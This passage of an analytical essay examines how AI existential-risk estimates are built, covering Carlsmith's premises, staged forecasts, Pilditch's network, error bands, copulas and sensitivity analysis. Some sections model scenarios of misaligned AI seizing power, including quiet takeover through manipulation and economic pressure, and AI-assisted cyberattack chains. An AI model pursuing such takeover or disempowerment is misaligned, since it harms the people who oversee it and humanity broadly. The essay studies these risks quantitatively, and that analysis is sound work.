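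This result suggests that the premises share a cause, at least in people's minds. Even a solid version of it wouldn't prove that any reviewer made a mistake. A gloomy reviewer may have conditioned correctly and given high numbers throughout because they believe alignment is hard and institutions are weak. A reader who isn't sure which reviewer to believe is in the same position as the reader torn between two views, and should raise the later numbers accordingly.

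### Extreme probabilities and long lists

Yudkowsky also argues, and Carlsmith concedes, that a longer list of stages produces a smaller product because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If the true probability of an event is 90% and someone splits it into 20 stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 99.5%. Few people would give an estimate that high 20 times. If they give 95% for each stage instead, the total is 36%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

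Kaufman agrees that forecasters have to guard against this. His first cryonics model had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. To illustrate the inconsistency, he imagines a person who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. Those answers are consistent only if the two wars always happen together. As for motive, he says he wanted cryonics to work. He would have signed up if the model's result had been above a probability he chose before building it.

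Reluctance to use extreme numbers can also make catastrophe look more likely. Soares lists conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive, and giving them middling probabilities lowers the estimated chance of survival. If two dozen things must go right on the first attempt and each is assigned 95%, multiplying gives a 29% chance of survival. If this objection applies to Carlsmith's list, it applies to lists like these too.

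The remaining objection, that people neglect alternative routes, is about which conditions are necessary. Kaufman defends his own estimate by saying he sees only one serious route to revival, since he gives physically repairing a frozen body less than a 0.1% chance.

Kaufman also argues more generally that the method works elsewhere. Businesses often estimate how many visitors will buy something by estimating the share who pass each step on the way, and he says this does much better than guessing the final rate directly. That is fair evidence for breaking problems down, but a shop can measure its conditional probabilities by watching thousands of people reach the fourth step and counting how many continue, whereas nobody has observed even one world pass Carlsmith's third premise.

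Other defenders of the method joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is exact, so having many stages isn't an error in itself. The errors are treating an optional stage as required and failing to condition properly on earlier stages, and a critic should be able to point to the stage where one of these occurred. Carlsmith also replies to critics of long lists that a direct guess can hide how many things have to go wrong together.

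### People overestimate conjunctions

Experiments on how people judge compound events support Carlsmith's worry. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from containers. One bet paid out if a single draw from a half-red container was red, a 50% chance. Another paid out if seven draws in a row from a 90% red container were all red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its probability of winning was 0.90⁷, or 48%.

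Participants made the opposite mistake when only one of several events had to happen. Most preferred the single 50% draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a container that was 10% red, even though the second bet wins 52% of the time. The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of one step, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little.

So a direct guess at a conjunction tends to be too high, while Yudkowsky says that a product of estimated stages tends to be too low. Both can be true, since Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance at each step and misjudged the combination, whereas forecasters who multiply combine the steps correctly but may misjudge the steps themselves. The marble draws were also independent by design. When steps share a strong common cause, a person who stays close to the probability of a single step may be nearer the truth than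 one who multiplies. The experiments suggest that replacing a staged estimate with a hunch is risky, but they don't measure how large the error in a staged estimate is.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

A recent dispute shows how the argument goes when both sides know about the fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long rebuttal. He restated the five stages of the estimate, and the blogger agreed that the restatement was accurate. The last column is calculated.

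| Obstacle to catastrophe | Chance that it prevents one, if the earlier obstacles fail | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Other alignment methods fix the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch the AI misbehaving, shut it down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% |
| Advanced AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

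Bentham's Bulldog anticipated this charge. He says that he explicitly conditions on the earlier obstacles having failed and that people can err in both directions. He also says his case differs from Silver's, because a candidate who wins three stages will probably win the rest, while a misaligned AI might still fail to kill everyone.

Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the most obvious mistakes aren't clearly present. He objects to a remark in the review about taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by general uncertainty about claims of that kind. As an example, he imagines splitting a century of living alongside superintelligence into 100 one-year steps. A 99% chance of surviving each year sounds modest, but it implies a 63% chance of dying out within the century. A world that has lived safely with superintelligence for 67 years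 has learned a great deal about whether it is safe, and a forecaster who still gives 99% for the 68th year ignores that evidence.

Dependence between the second and third stages affects the 2.6% most. Suppose alignment is either easy, so that any given approach works 90% of the time, or hard, so that it works 20% of the time. For ordinary training to have a 70% chance of success, the probability that alignment is easy must be about 71%. If ordinary training then fails, that probability drops to 24%, and the chance that another approach works is 37%. Replacing the 70% in the third row with 37% raises the total from 2.6% to 5.5%.

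Bentham's Bulldog could reply that the later methods will be much better than ordinary training, so 70% is right even after a failure. That may be true, but he would have to defend that claim, and saying that he conditioned isn't enough. Dependence could also have the opposite effect in the fourth row. If alignment is hard, AI systems may misbehave early and often, which would give people more chances to react.

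The exchange also depended on what the second stage covers. The review refers to RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Harms took that literally and argued that developers may hardly use RLHF to build superintelligence. A reader pointed out that the blogger probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general, and Harms added a note conceding that much of his section might fall flat. The wording also changes the arithmetic, because if the second stage covers every ordinary method, its failure lowers the third stage's chance of success much more than the failure of one technique would.

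Harms also complains that the list leaves out other ways superintelligence could end in disaster. The review covers one of them, misuse by people, separately and gives it an 8% probability. If the two risks are independent, their combined probability is 10.4%, four times the headline figure.

### What "alignment is hard" has to cover

A conditional probability is hard to estimate when its condition holds in many different kinds of world. In 2023 a group built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a visual modelling program. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises, switch to those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and give some weight to general reasons for doubting the whole argument. The model treats people's estimates for the six premises as independent, though its builders admit they probably are not.

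Participants in a workshop on this model had trouble with Carlsmith's third premise, which concerns the difficulty of alignment. They took it to mean that at least one misaligned system exists and that any given system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Under that reading, a careful company's AI could be well-behaved while a reckless competitor's is not. Anyone estimating the probability of the fourth premise, which concerns $1 trillion of damage, therefore has to consider several possible worlds and average over them.

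The table gives invented numbers for four such worlds, all consistent with alignment being hard.

| World in which alignment is hard | Share of such worlds | Chance of $1 trillion of damage | Chance that it then grows into full disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI systems already help with defence | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Early accidents provoke a strong response | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| A misaligned AI appears too suddenly for any response | 15% | 95% | 90% |
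| Change is slow, but every system is misaligned | 25% | 90% | 60% |

Averaging the third column gives about 64% for premise 4, close to Carlsmith's 65%. Premise 5 has to be averaged with different shares, because it covers only the worlds that reach $1 trillion of damage. The two dangerous worlds make up 40% of the total before the damage and 58% after it. Averaging the last column with the updated shares gives 48% for premise 5, compared with 37.5% using the original shares. This correction raises the chance that premises 4 and 5 both hold from 24% to 31%.

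Several participants suggested splitting the third premise into two questions, one about how likely somebody is to build misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also noted that people's ability to detect misalignment would affect which systems get deployed. An analyst could go further and give each world its own branch, as a Bayesian network allows. Each estimate would then be easier to think about, but there would be more of them, and somebody would still have to estimate how likely each world is.

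The $1 trillion threshold in premise 4 raised a different problem. Participants considered takeovers in which an AI gains power through legal transactions, or through quiet manipulation and economic pressure. These might cause no visible disaster before the end, so they could happen without passing through premise 4. The probability a person gives that premise therefore depends on whether they had a visibly destructive or a quiet takeover in mind.

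### Conditioning on the previous step

The same problem arises in models of nearer-term risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how criminals and governments might use AI in cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into up to 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from machine to machine. The tactics come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. Some tactics split further into techniques, which the models combine with AND and OR gates.

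Murray and colleagues assume that every tactic in a model is necessary, and they leave out tactics whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. They ask experts for the probability that an attacker succeeds at each tactic, assuming success at the previous one, and then multiply these probabilities.

Assuming that every step is necessary greatly reduces how many numbers an analyst needs. Fully describing how 14 yes-or-no steps can succeed and fail together takes 16,383 numbers. With the chain rule, finding the probability that all of them succeed takes only 14, because the analyst can ignore cases such as an attacker who fails at step three and carries on.

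The tradeoff is that the models can be used to answer few other questions. Murray and colleagues say that their network can't provide the probability of succeeding at one arbitrary tactic given success at another. For example, a defender who has found an intruder moving between machines can't use it to work out how the intruder probably got in. Pilditch's complete tables allow that kind of backward reasoning.

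Murray and colleagues argue that, because every tactic is necessary, conditioning on the previous tactic is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier ones. Necessity alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers always pass steps 1 and 3, unskilled attackers never do, and everyone passes step 2 half the time. The true chance of passing all three steps is 25%. But if we multiply the chance of passing step 1, the chance of passing step 2 given step 1, and the chance of passing step 3 given only step 2, we get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, because passing step 2 is no evidence of skill.

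The shortcut is right if passing the previous step also means having passed all the earlier ones, which holds when attackers take the steps in order and stop at the first failure. But the steps in these models need not follow the order of the attack, and an attacker may use the same tactic several times. The error may still be small in practice, because experts told that the attacker has reached the previous tactic will probably assume that every earlier step succeeded. Asking them to make that assumption would remove the doubt and need no extra numbers.

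The models deal with common causes in other ways. Each one fixes the type of attacker and target, which removes some of the variation in skill. The estimates also depend on how well the AI performs on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, so a more capable AI raises the chances of success at many steps together. Where evading defences is already part of succeeding at the other tactics, Murray and colleagues sometimes set its probability to 100%, which avoids the kind of double counting that produced 0.54% in Pilditch's network.

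Murray and colleagues also keep each expert's answers together by drawing all the numbers in each run of the simulation from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose one expert gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 30% each. Drawing from one expert at a time gives the average of the two experts' products, 45%, whereas averaging their answers before multiplying gives 36%. Human experts, nine in all, supplied estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact results.

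In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe their simplifications. Their gates have no leaks. They also don't model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it, although better odds should attract more attackers. Suppose a capable AI is available half the time, and raises the number of attackers from 100 to 200 and their success rate from 10% to 20%. The average number of successful attacks is then 25, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 22.5.

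The companion paper mentions copulas as a way to handle shared causes that nobody can identify, but doesn't use them. A copula is a function that ties separate probability distributions together while leaving each one unchanged. For yes-or-no premises, choosing a copula means choosing a point between the Fréchet bounds. If five premises each have a probability of 80%, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the most common copula, which is based on the bell curve, gives a probability of about 51% that all five hold, compared with 33% under independence.

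Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends copulas and Markov chains for modelling AI in business processes. In a Markov chain, the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The states can include partial failures, which the cyber models rule out by treating every tactic as a plain success or failure. Perrier's example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Introducing AI into one of these stages can change how failures there spread to the others, even if it makes failures rarer on average.

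Both tools need a number for the strength of the dependence. Where data on AI are missing, Perrier proposes starting with figures from similar processes, such as older warehouse robots, and revising them as records come in. A delivery firm can do that within months. No such records exist for the premises of an existential catastrophe, so a correlation of, say, 0.5 would be another expert judgement, and one that few experts have practice in making.

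## What plus or minus 5 or 10 points means, and how it passes through a product

Most of the probabilities in these models are expert judgements, and so is any number for how strongly the premises depend on each other. Many modellers therefore put an uncertainty band on each number and calculate a band for the result. Pilditch's 1.68%, plus or minus 1.25 points, comes from such a calculation. The 1.25 points measure how much the result varies when each number in the network moves independently within the band he chose for it. They don't cover mistakes in the network's structure or errors that push several numbers the same way.

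### A probability and doubt about it

An analyst who gives a premise a 50% probability may have good reasons for exactly that number or almost none. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* illustrates this with two imaginary groups of 100 experts. Estimates for a premise run from 48% to 52% in one group and from 20% to 80% in the other. Both groups average 50%, but the first average deserves much more trust, and an uncertainty band records that difference.

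The band doesn't change the probability of a single event. Suppose one coin is fair and another is biased, and the biased coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Each coin has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 34% for the biased one (the average of 4% and 64%), because the same unknown probability enters the product twice.

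Pilditch's contest entry shows how easily people confuse the two. The Future Fund, which ran the contest, would have treated an estimate below 7% or above 35% as a major reason to change its views. Pilditch's risk given a build is 5.32%, plus or minus 3.42 points, so the top of his band is 8.74%, which is above the 7% threshold. He tells the judges that they may use the upper ends of his bands if they wish. But someone who accepts his model should still bet at 5.32%, and should use the band to judge how far new research might move that number. The 8.74% isn't a more cautious version of the same probability.

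Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides too much when ignorance is the main problem. He imagines a six-sided die on which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 17%. As many as four could have one, so the "plausibility" is 67%. Assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones gives a probability of 33%.

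A stated probability of 25% could reflect very different amounts of evidence. One expert may have enough evidence to settle the question, with a quarter of it in favour of catastrophe and three quarters against. Another may have almost no evidence, split in the same ratio. Lohn calculates a plausibility of catastrophe of 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

If the premises are independent and there is no evidence either way about one of them, the belief that all of them hold is zero, but that premise doesn't lower the plausibility. Only evidence that the premise is false can lower it. The method's weakness is that a government deciding how much to spend still has to choose a number between belief and plausibility, which may be far apart.

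### One standard deviation and a full range

Pilditch defines each band as one standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically fall from their average. If the values follow a bell curve, about 68% lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. So "80%, plus or minus 10" means roughly one draw in three falls outside 70 to 90%.

Other modellers use "plus or minus 10" for the outer limits. If the limits are 70% and 90% and every value between them is equally likely, the standard deviation is 5.8 points. If the likelihood instead peaks at 80% and falls in a straight line to zero at each limit, the standard deviation is 4.1 points. This is called a triangular distribution and is common in risk analysis. "Plus or minus 10" can therefore mean more than twice as much uncertainty in one model as in another.

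The difference is largest for susceptibility, which Pilditch puts at 20%, plus or minus 14.16 points. He allows for values as high as about 50%, two standard deviations up, but a reader who takes the 14.16 points as a limit would think he rules out anything above 34%.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking experts for a most likely value and the two ends of a confidence interval, then fitting a distribution to the answers. An expert can place the upper end farther from the most likely value than the lower end, which a single plus-or-minus figure can't express.

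### The bands in Pilditch's network

Pilditch attaches bands to 30 numbers and leaves 43 without one.

| Numbers in the 2070 network | Band, in points | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Five inputs | 14.16 | To cover a broad range of estimates, such as 50 to 80% for feasibility |
| 20 table entries between 10% and 80% | 10 | Mostly none |
| Five table entries of 1%, 95% or 100% | 5 | Room for unforeseen events, for two of them |
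| 43 zeros | None | He holds these cases to be impossible |

He adds the bands to avoid false precision, but 14.16 is itself strangely precise, and he doesn't explain it. It probably comes from his assumption that the bands widen steadily each year until 2070, not from data. He also gives all five inputs the same band, although he took feasibility from existing forecasts and says susceptibility needs much more research.

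Pilditch calls the central values of his guessed entries placeholders, and he rarely defends the bands around them. A 10-point band is also small next to the disagreement among people who have studied these questions. On the difficulty of alignment, Soares gave 95%, while Carlsmith gave 40% in his six-premise argument and 35% in the shorter one, a gap of at least 55 points. Ten points is too little for a premise like that if the band is meant to represent disagreement. It may be right for one person's uncertainty, but then the final band doesn't show what other experts would conclude.

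One of his entries doesn't fit a symmetric band. He gives a 10% chance, plus or minus 10 points, of a catastrophe when there is no incentive, but says that this ranges from 0 to 40%. That range extends 10 points below the average and 30 points above it.

### Bands that run past 0 or 100%

A bell curve centred on 100% puts half of its draws above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The software has to replace or discard those draws, and either option changes the average.

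Pilditch puts power at 100%, plus or minus 5 points. The draws below 100% fall short by about 4 points on average, or 0.8 standard deviations. If the software caps higher draws at 100%, half of the draws have no shortfall, so the average is about 98%. If it discards draws above 100% and draws again, every value is below 100% and the average is about 96%.

The same problem affects the 1% entries, which give the probability that people want an AGI they can see is misaligned and beyond their control. A band of 5 points puts 42% of the draws below zero. Setting those draws to zero raises the average to 2.5%, and redrawing them raises it to 4.4%, more than four times the 1% Pilditch argued for.

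| Entry and band | Average if capped | Average if redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 100% ± 5 | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 95% ± 5 | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| 20% ± 14.16 | 20.5% | 22.3% |
| 10% ± 10 | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| 1% ± 5 | 2.5% | 4.4% |

Pilditch wrote his model in R, a programming language for statistics, and says it accepts any shape of distribution. His essay doesn't say which shape he used or how the model handled impossible draws, but his results give a strong clue. The table below compares his results with hand calculations that apply each rule to all 30 banded numbers, assuming independent draws from bell curves.

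| Method | Risk by 2070 | Probability of a build by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Central values only | 1.58% | 32.2% |
| Capping | 1.60% | 32.1% |
| Redrawing | 1.70% (± 1.27) | 31.7% (± 10.0) |
| Pilditch's simulation | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 31.55% (± 10.02) |

Redrawing impossible values fits both figures and both bands, while capping them misses the averages by more than five times the typical chance error over 10,000 runs. So the simulation very probably drew each number independently and redrew the impossible values, which supports the earlier explanation for the rise from 1.58% to 1.68%. Redrawing also lowered the numbers near 100%, which made the rise smaller.

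The usual remedy is a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100% and can be skewed in either direction. To get an average m and a standard deviation s, an analyst calculates n = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 and uses mn and (1 − m)n as the curve's two parameters. For susceptibility, with m = 0.20 and s = 0.1416, n is 6.98, the parameters are 1.40 and 5.58, and the average stays at exactly 20%.

The formula works only if n is positive, so s² must be smaller than m(1 − m). When m is 100%, m(1 − m) is zero and no spread is possible, because draws can't average 100% if some are below it and none are above it. An analyst who wants to allow for surprises has to lower the central value first, perhaps to 96%.

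A beta distribution can match 1%, plus or minus 5 points, but about 85% of its draws are below 0.1%, and a small minority are around 10% or higher. That might suit someone who thinks the entry is almost certainly zero but could be badly wrong. Someone who meant "about 1%, perhaps a few points more" should use a much smaller band.

### How independent errors combine

Bands are easier to follow through a product when you express each one as a relative error, which is the band divided by the value it surrounds. A band of 10 points is a 50% error on a premise of 20%, but only about 10% on a premise of 95%.

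The rule for combining relative errors follows from the definition of the standard deviation. Its square equals the average of the squared values minus the square of the average. If a number has average m and relative error r, the average of its square is therefore m²(1 + r²). For independent numbers, the average of a product is the product of the averages, and this also holds for their squares. Dividing out the m² terms leaves, for a product of two numbers X and Y:

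1 + r² (product) = (1 + r² of X) × (1 + r² of Y)

When the errors are small, the term that multiplies them together is negligible and the squares simply add:

r² (product) ≈ r² of X + r² of Y

Multiplying a premise of 20% by one of 95%, each plus or minus 10 points, gives 19% with a relative error of 51%, or about 9.8 points. If the 95% were exact, the error would be 9.5 points. The relative errors are squared before they are added, so the larger one dominates, and uncertainty about a nearly certain premise adds very little.

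The identical error bands on Pilditch's inputs therefore don't affect the product equally. An error of 14.16 points is 22% of the estimate for feasibility and for design, but 71% of the estimate for susceptibility. The product of the three is 8.45%, plus or minus 6.8 points, and most of that uncertainty comes from susceptibility.

A long product can also look more precise than it is. Five independent premises of 50%, each plus or minus 10 points, multiply to 3.1%, plus or minus 1.5 points. The error is smaller in points, but it has grown from 20% of the estimate to 47%. Pilditch's plus or minus 1.25 points looks small for the same reason, but it is about three quarters of his estimate.

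### Bands that move together

The squares of the errors add only if the errors are independent. Some numbers will then be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If one mistaken belief affects several numbers, they are all wrong in the same direction.

Feasibility, design and susceptibility could easily share such a belief. A forecaster who underestimates the pace of AI progress will probably put all three too low, since more capable systems are easier to build and people will connect them to more things. Setting all three one band lower gives a risk of 0.28%, and setting them one band higher gives 4.0%:

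0.508 × 0.508 × 0.058 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0.28%

0.792 × 0.792 × 0.342 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 4.0%

If opacity and system blindness also vary, the range is 0.20% to 5.4%. The chance that three bell-curve inputs are all at least one band too low is about 0.4% if their errors are independent and 16% if they are perfectly correlated.

Pilditch's own revisions give some evidence that his doubts about the parameters are linked. In the amended version of *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, he writes that several of them have probably risen since he chose them, because of the rapid development of GPT models. One development moved several numbers in the same direction within months, which shouldn't happen often if his doubts about them were independent.

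Links between the errors also raise the average risk. If the errors in feasibility, design and susceptibility are perfectly linked, the average product of the three rises from 8.45% to 11.5%, before any adjustment at the edges, and the risk rises from 1.58% to 2.1%. The product gains more when high values coincide than it loses when low values coincide, which is also why two heads were more likely with the biased coin.

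Errors in the estimates can be linked even when the premises are independent, so linked errors are a separate issue from the dependence between premises in the earlier comparison with the Fréchet bounds. For example, a viable design and a susceptible setting might be unrelated events, but one person could make the same mistake in estimating both. A model that correctly treats the events as independent can therefore still have a band that is too narrow.

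### Most results lie below the average

Draws from a product cluster at low values, with a long tail of high ones. Suppose two independent premises each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, but their median is 9%.

The results of Pilditch's simulation must be lopsided too, because two standard deviations below the mean of 1.68% would be a negative risk. If they roughly follow a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 1.35% and 90% of the runs fall between about 0.5% and 4%. Such an interval would be more informative than "plus or minus 1.25".

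Bates based his argument on this effect. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises but assuming that someone invents AGI. The average answers to the six questions were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

He then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of aliens. Slightly more than half of his results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. His best estimate is 1.6%, and he concludes that the risk is probably below 3%.

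To test the method, he replaced the survey answers with Carlsmith's six numbers, each varied by no more than 1%. The spread almost vanished, and the result matched the ordinary product. This is good evidence that the simulation works as he intended and that the long tail comes from disagreement among respondents.

But the simulation can't turn 18.7% into 1.6%. Since he draws the six answers independently, the average of the products has to equal the product of the averages, apart from chance, and that is still about 18.7%. The 1.6% is a different summary, the geometric mean of odds, which is found by converting all 5,000 results to odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the answer back to a probability.

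Which summary to use depends on what the results represent. If each result is equally likely to be the true risk, the probability of a catastrophe is their ordinary average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 20% should expect a catastrophe with probability 10%. Bates claims that people worried about AI systematically overestimate the risk because they reason badly about skewed distributions. The median and the geometric mean don't show that, since a person who says 18.7% may be reporting the average correctly.

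The geometric mean also multiplies its inputs, so a single zero among the 5,000 results would make it zero. To use it, Bates had to change every answer of 0 to 1% and every 100% to 99%. These replacements are guesses, and they affect the result more than they should. If one of the 42 people had answered 0 to one question, replacing that 0 with one in a billion instead of 1% would cut the geometric mean by about a third, but would lower the question's ordinary average by less than 0.03 points.

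The geometric mean of odds can be a reasonable choice when several forecasters estimate the same event and the analyst wants one pooled forecast. Each answer is then a noisy estimate of the same number, and this average keeps very high answers from dominating. It would make sense to pool the 42 direct estimates of the overall risk this way. But most of the 5,000 products mix answers from several people, so they may describe a combination of views that nobody holds.

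Random mixing also removes any correlation between one person's answers, and he concedes that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the premises are correlated. Respondents who gave a high number to one question may well have given high numbers to others, as Carlsmith's reviewers tended to. If so, keeping each person's answers together would raise the average above 18.7%. The higher direct estimate of 23.2% fits this explanation, although people may also have overestimated the conjunction, as they do in experiments.

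His practical advice holds despite these objections. A funder who thinks the risk has an even chance of being very low and a small chance of being extremely high should pay for research that could tell which it is. An ordinary average of 18.7% would not show the value of that research.

The distinction also undermines the agreement Pilditch noticed between his estimate and this one. His 1.68% is an ordinary average that includes the chance that nobody builds an AGI by 2070, while the 1.6% is a geometric mean that assumes AGI exists. The comparable figures are 5.32% for Pilditch and 18.7% for Bates, which is more than three times as high.

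### A narrow interval from 23 uncertain numbers

A preprint posted in June 2026 puts the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of only 11.3 to 14.4%. Its model has six threats, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself or one that resists being switched off. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, each with a probability of failing when needed. The model multiplies these probabilities for each threat and adds the six products.

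For the self-improving AI, the starting probability is 15%. The barriers are containment (60% chance of failure), limits on computing power (40%) and alignment techniques (45%). The path therefore contributes 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 1.6%.

Every barrier has a triangular distribution with outer limits exactly 10 points on each side of its peak. The sources often provide little support for these ranges. According to the notes for several of them, no direct quotation supports the range, and the number is an inference from a general discussion.

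The simulation runs 1,000 times and draws every number independently. With 23 numbers spread over six paths, some are high and others low in almost every run, so the total varies little. Each path alone has a relative error of about 20%, but the sum of six independent paths has a relative error of only about 9%. A hand calculation from the published ranges gives an interval of about 11 to 15%, slightly wider than the reported one.

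Some of the 23 numbers can't be independent under the model's own assumptions. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power are each a barrier on three of the six paths, yet in a single run the same technique can be strong on one path and weak on another. If all 23 numbers moved together, the 90% interval would run from about 6% to 23%. The real relationship is presumably somewhere between complete independence and perfect correlation.

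In the preprint, setting all six starting probabilities to their lowest values lowers the risk to about 8%, and setting them to their highest raises it to about 18%. Both results are well outside the 90% interval, although the barriers haven't changed. The preprint acknowledges that it leaves out correlated failures, but it describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness. The interval is narrow mostly because of the assumption of independence. Running the simulation a million times would locate the ends of the interval more precisely without making it wider.

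### The Lewis review of reactor risk

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty half a century ago. The US government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) used event trees and fault trees to calculate how often a reactor core would melt. It estimated about once in 20,000 years of operation per reactor, with an upper bound of about once in 3,000 years.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group supported the general method, but couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It believed the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated", and blamed a lack of data, questionable statistical procedures and an inability to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. Such a failure happened in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when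 a worker's candle set fire to insulation and the flames destroyed cables serving many different systems.

When a link between two failures was suspected but couldn't be measured, the *Reactor Safety Study* sometimes used the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the product that assumes independence and the probability of the less likely failure. For two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, independence gives one joint failure in a million, and the upper limit is one in 1,000. The midpoint is about one in 32,000. That is a reasonable compromise if an analyst must give a number, but no evidence favours it over other values in a range that spans a factor of 1,000.

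Murray and colleagues hope to use intervals and simulation to make overall claims about AI risk with high confidence. They base some of the numbers in their cyberattack models on real incidents and test scores. They also sample all of one expert's answers together, which preserves some of the links between those answers. The 1978 reviewers distrusted a study's error bounds even though the study had operating records for pumps and valves. Pilditch's network and the June 2026 model have no comparable records for most of their numbers, so their error bounds deserve less trust than the ones the reviewers rejected.

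## Which premises and which choices move the result

Even rough bands can show which numbers in a model are worth more research. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when one of its inputs changes. Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* leaves this analysis to future work, but its numbers are enough to do most of it by hand.

### Percentages, points and Birnbaum importance

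A product changes in proportion to each of its factors, so the same percentage change in any factor has the same effect on the result. Pilditch's risk estimate rises from 1.58% to 1.73% if susceptibility rises from 20% to 22%, or if feasibility rises from 65% to 71.5%.

As with the error bands, adding the same number of percentage points to any premise raises the risk most when that premise is the smallest. Adding ten points to susceptibility raises the risk to 2.36%, while adding ten to design raises it only to 1.82%.

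Percentage-point changes are the better measure for someone who thinks each estimate could be wrong by a similar number of points. Proportional changes suit a policymaker comparing ways to reduce the risk, because halving the probability of any necessary condition halves the risk, however likely that condition was.

Engineers who work with fault trees measure the effect of points with Birnbaum importance, named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, describes the purpose of such measures as a coarse ranking of components by their influence on the system. For an event A and a top event X:

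importance of A = P(X given A) − P(X given not A)

In Pilditch's network, a catastrophe has a probability of 7.88% if the system is susceptible and 0 if it isn't, so susceptibility has an importance of 7.88 percentage points. *Birnbaum Importance Measure*, a documentation page from the software company PTC, also describes this kind of importance as the probability that everything else is in a state where the component decides the outcome. On that reading, in 7.88% of cases, susceptibility decides whether a catastrophe happens.

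The risk rises in a straight line with each input, and the importance is also the slope of that line. Raising susceptibility by ten percentage points therefore adds a tenth of 7.88, or 0.79 percentage points, to the risk. The table gives the same calculation for all five inputs, using Pilditch's central values for 2070.

| Input | Value | Birnbaum importance, in points | Risk with ten more points | Risk with a tenth more |
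|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible system | 20% | 7.88 | 2.36% | 1.73% |
| Opacity | 50% | 2.69 | 1.85% | 1.71% |
| Build feasible | 65% | 2.43 | 1.82% | 1.73% |
| Viable design | 65% | 2.43 | 1.82% | 1.73% |
| System blindness | 40% | 0.94 | 1.67% | 1.61% |

Opacity and system blindness have less effect in the last column because they aren't necessary conditions. A catastrophe can still happen when people understand both the AGI and its setting.

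Pilditch's own network gives little support to his expectation that, other things being equal, a proposition with several children has more impact than any one of those children. Viable design feeds directly into four other propositions and susceptibility into only one, yet susceptibility is more than three times as important. All four of design's children need the same design, so its 65% probability enters the risk calculation only once. System blindness has two children and is the least important proposition of all.

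### Where the spread comes from

An input can have a large effect per point and still add little uncertainty if its band is narrow. Multiplying the effect per point by the band, taken as one standard deviation, gives the change in risk when the input moves by that much. If the inputs' errors are independent, the sum of the squares of these changes approximates the variance of the risk. This first-order calculation ignores the extra effect of two inputs changing together.

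Only 11 of the 25 banded table entries affect the risk, since most of the incentive entries drop out.

| Source | Change in risk for one band, in points | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible system | 7.88 × 0.1416 = 1.116 | 1.246 |
| Opacity | 2.69 × 0.1416 = 0.380 | 0.145 |
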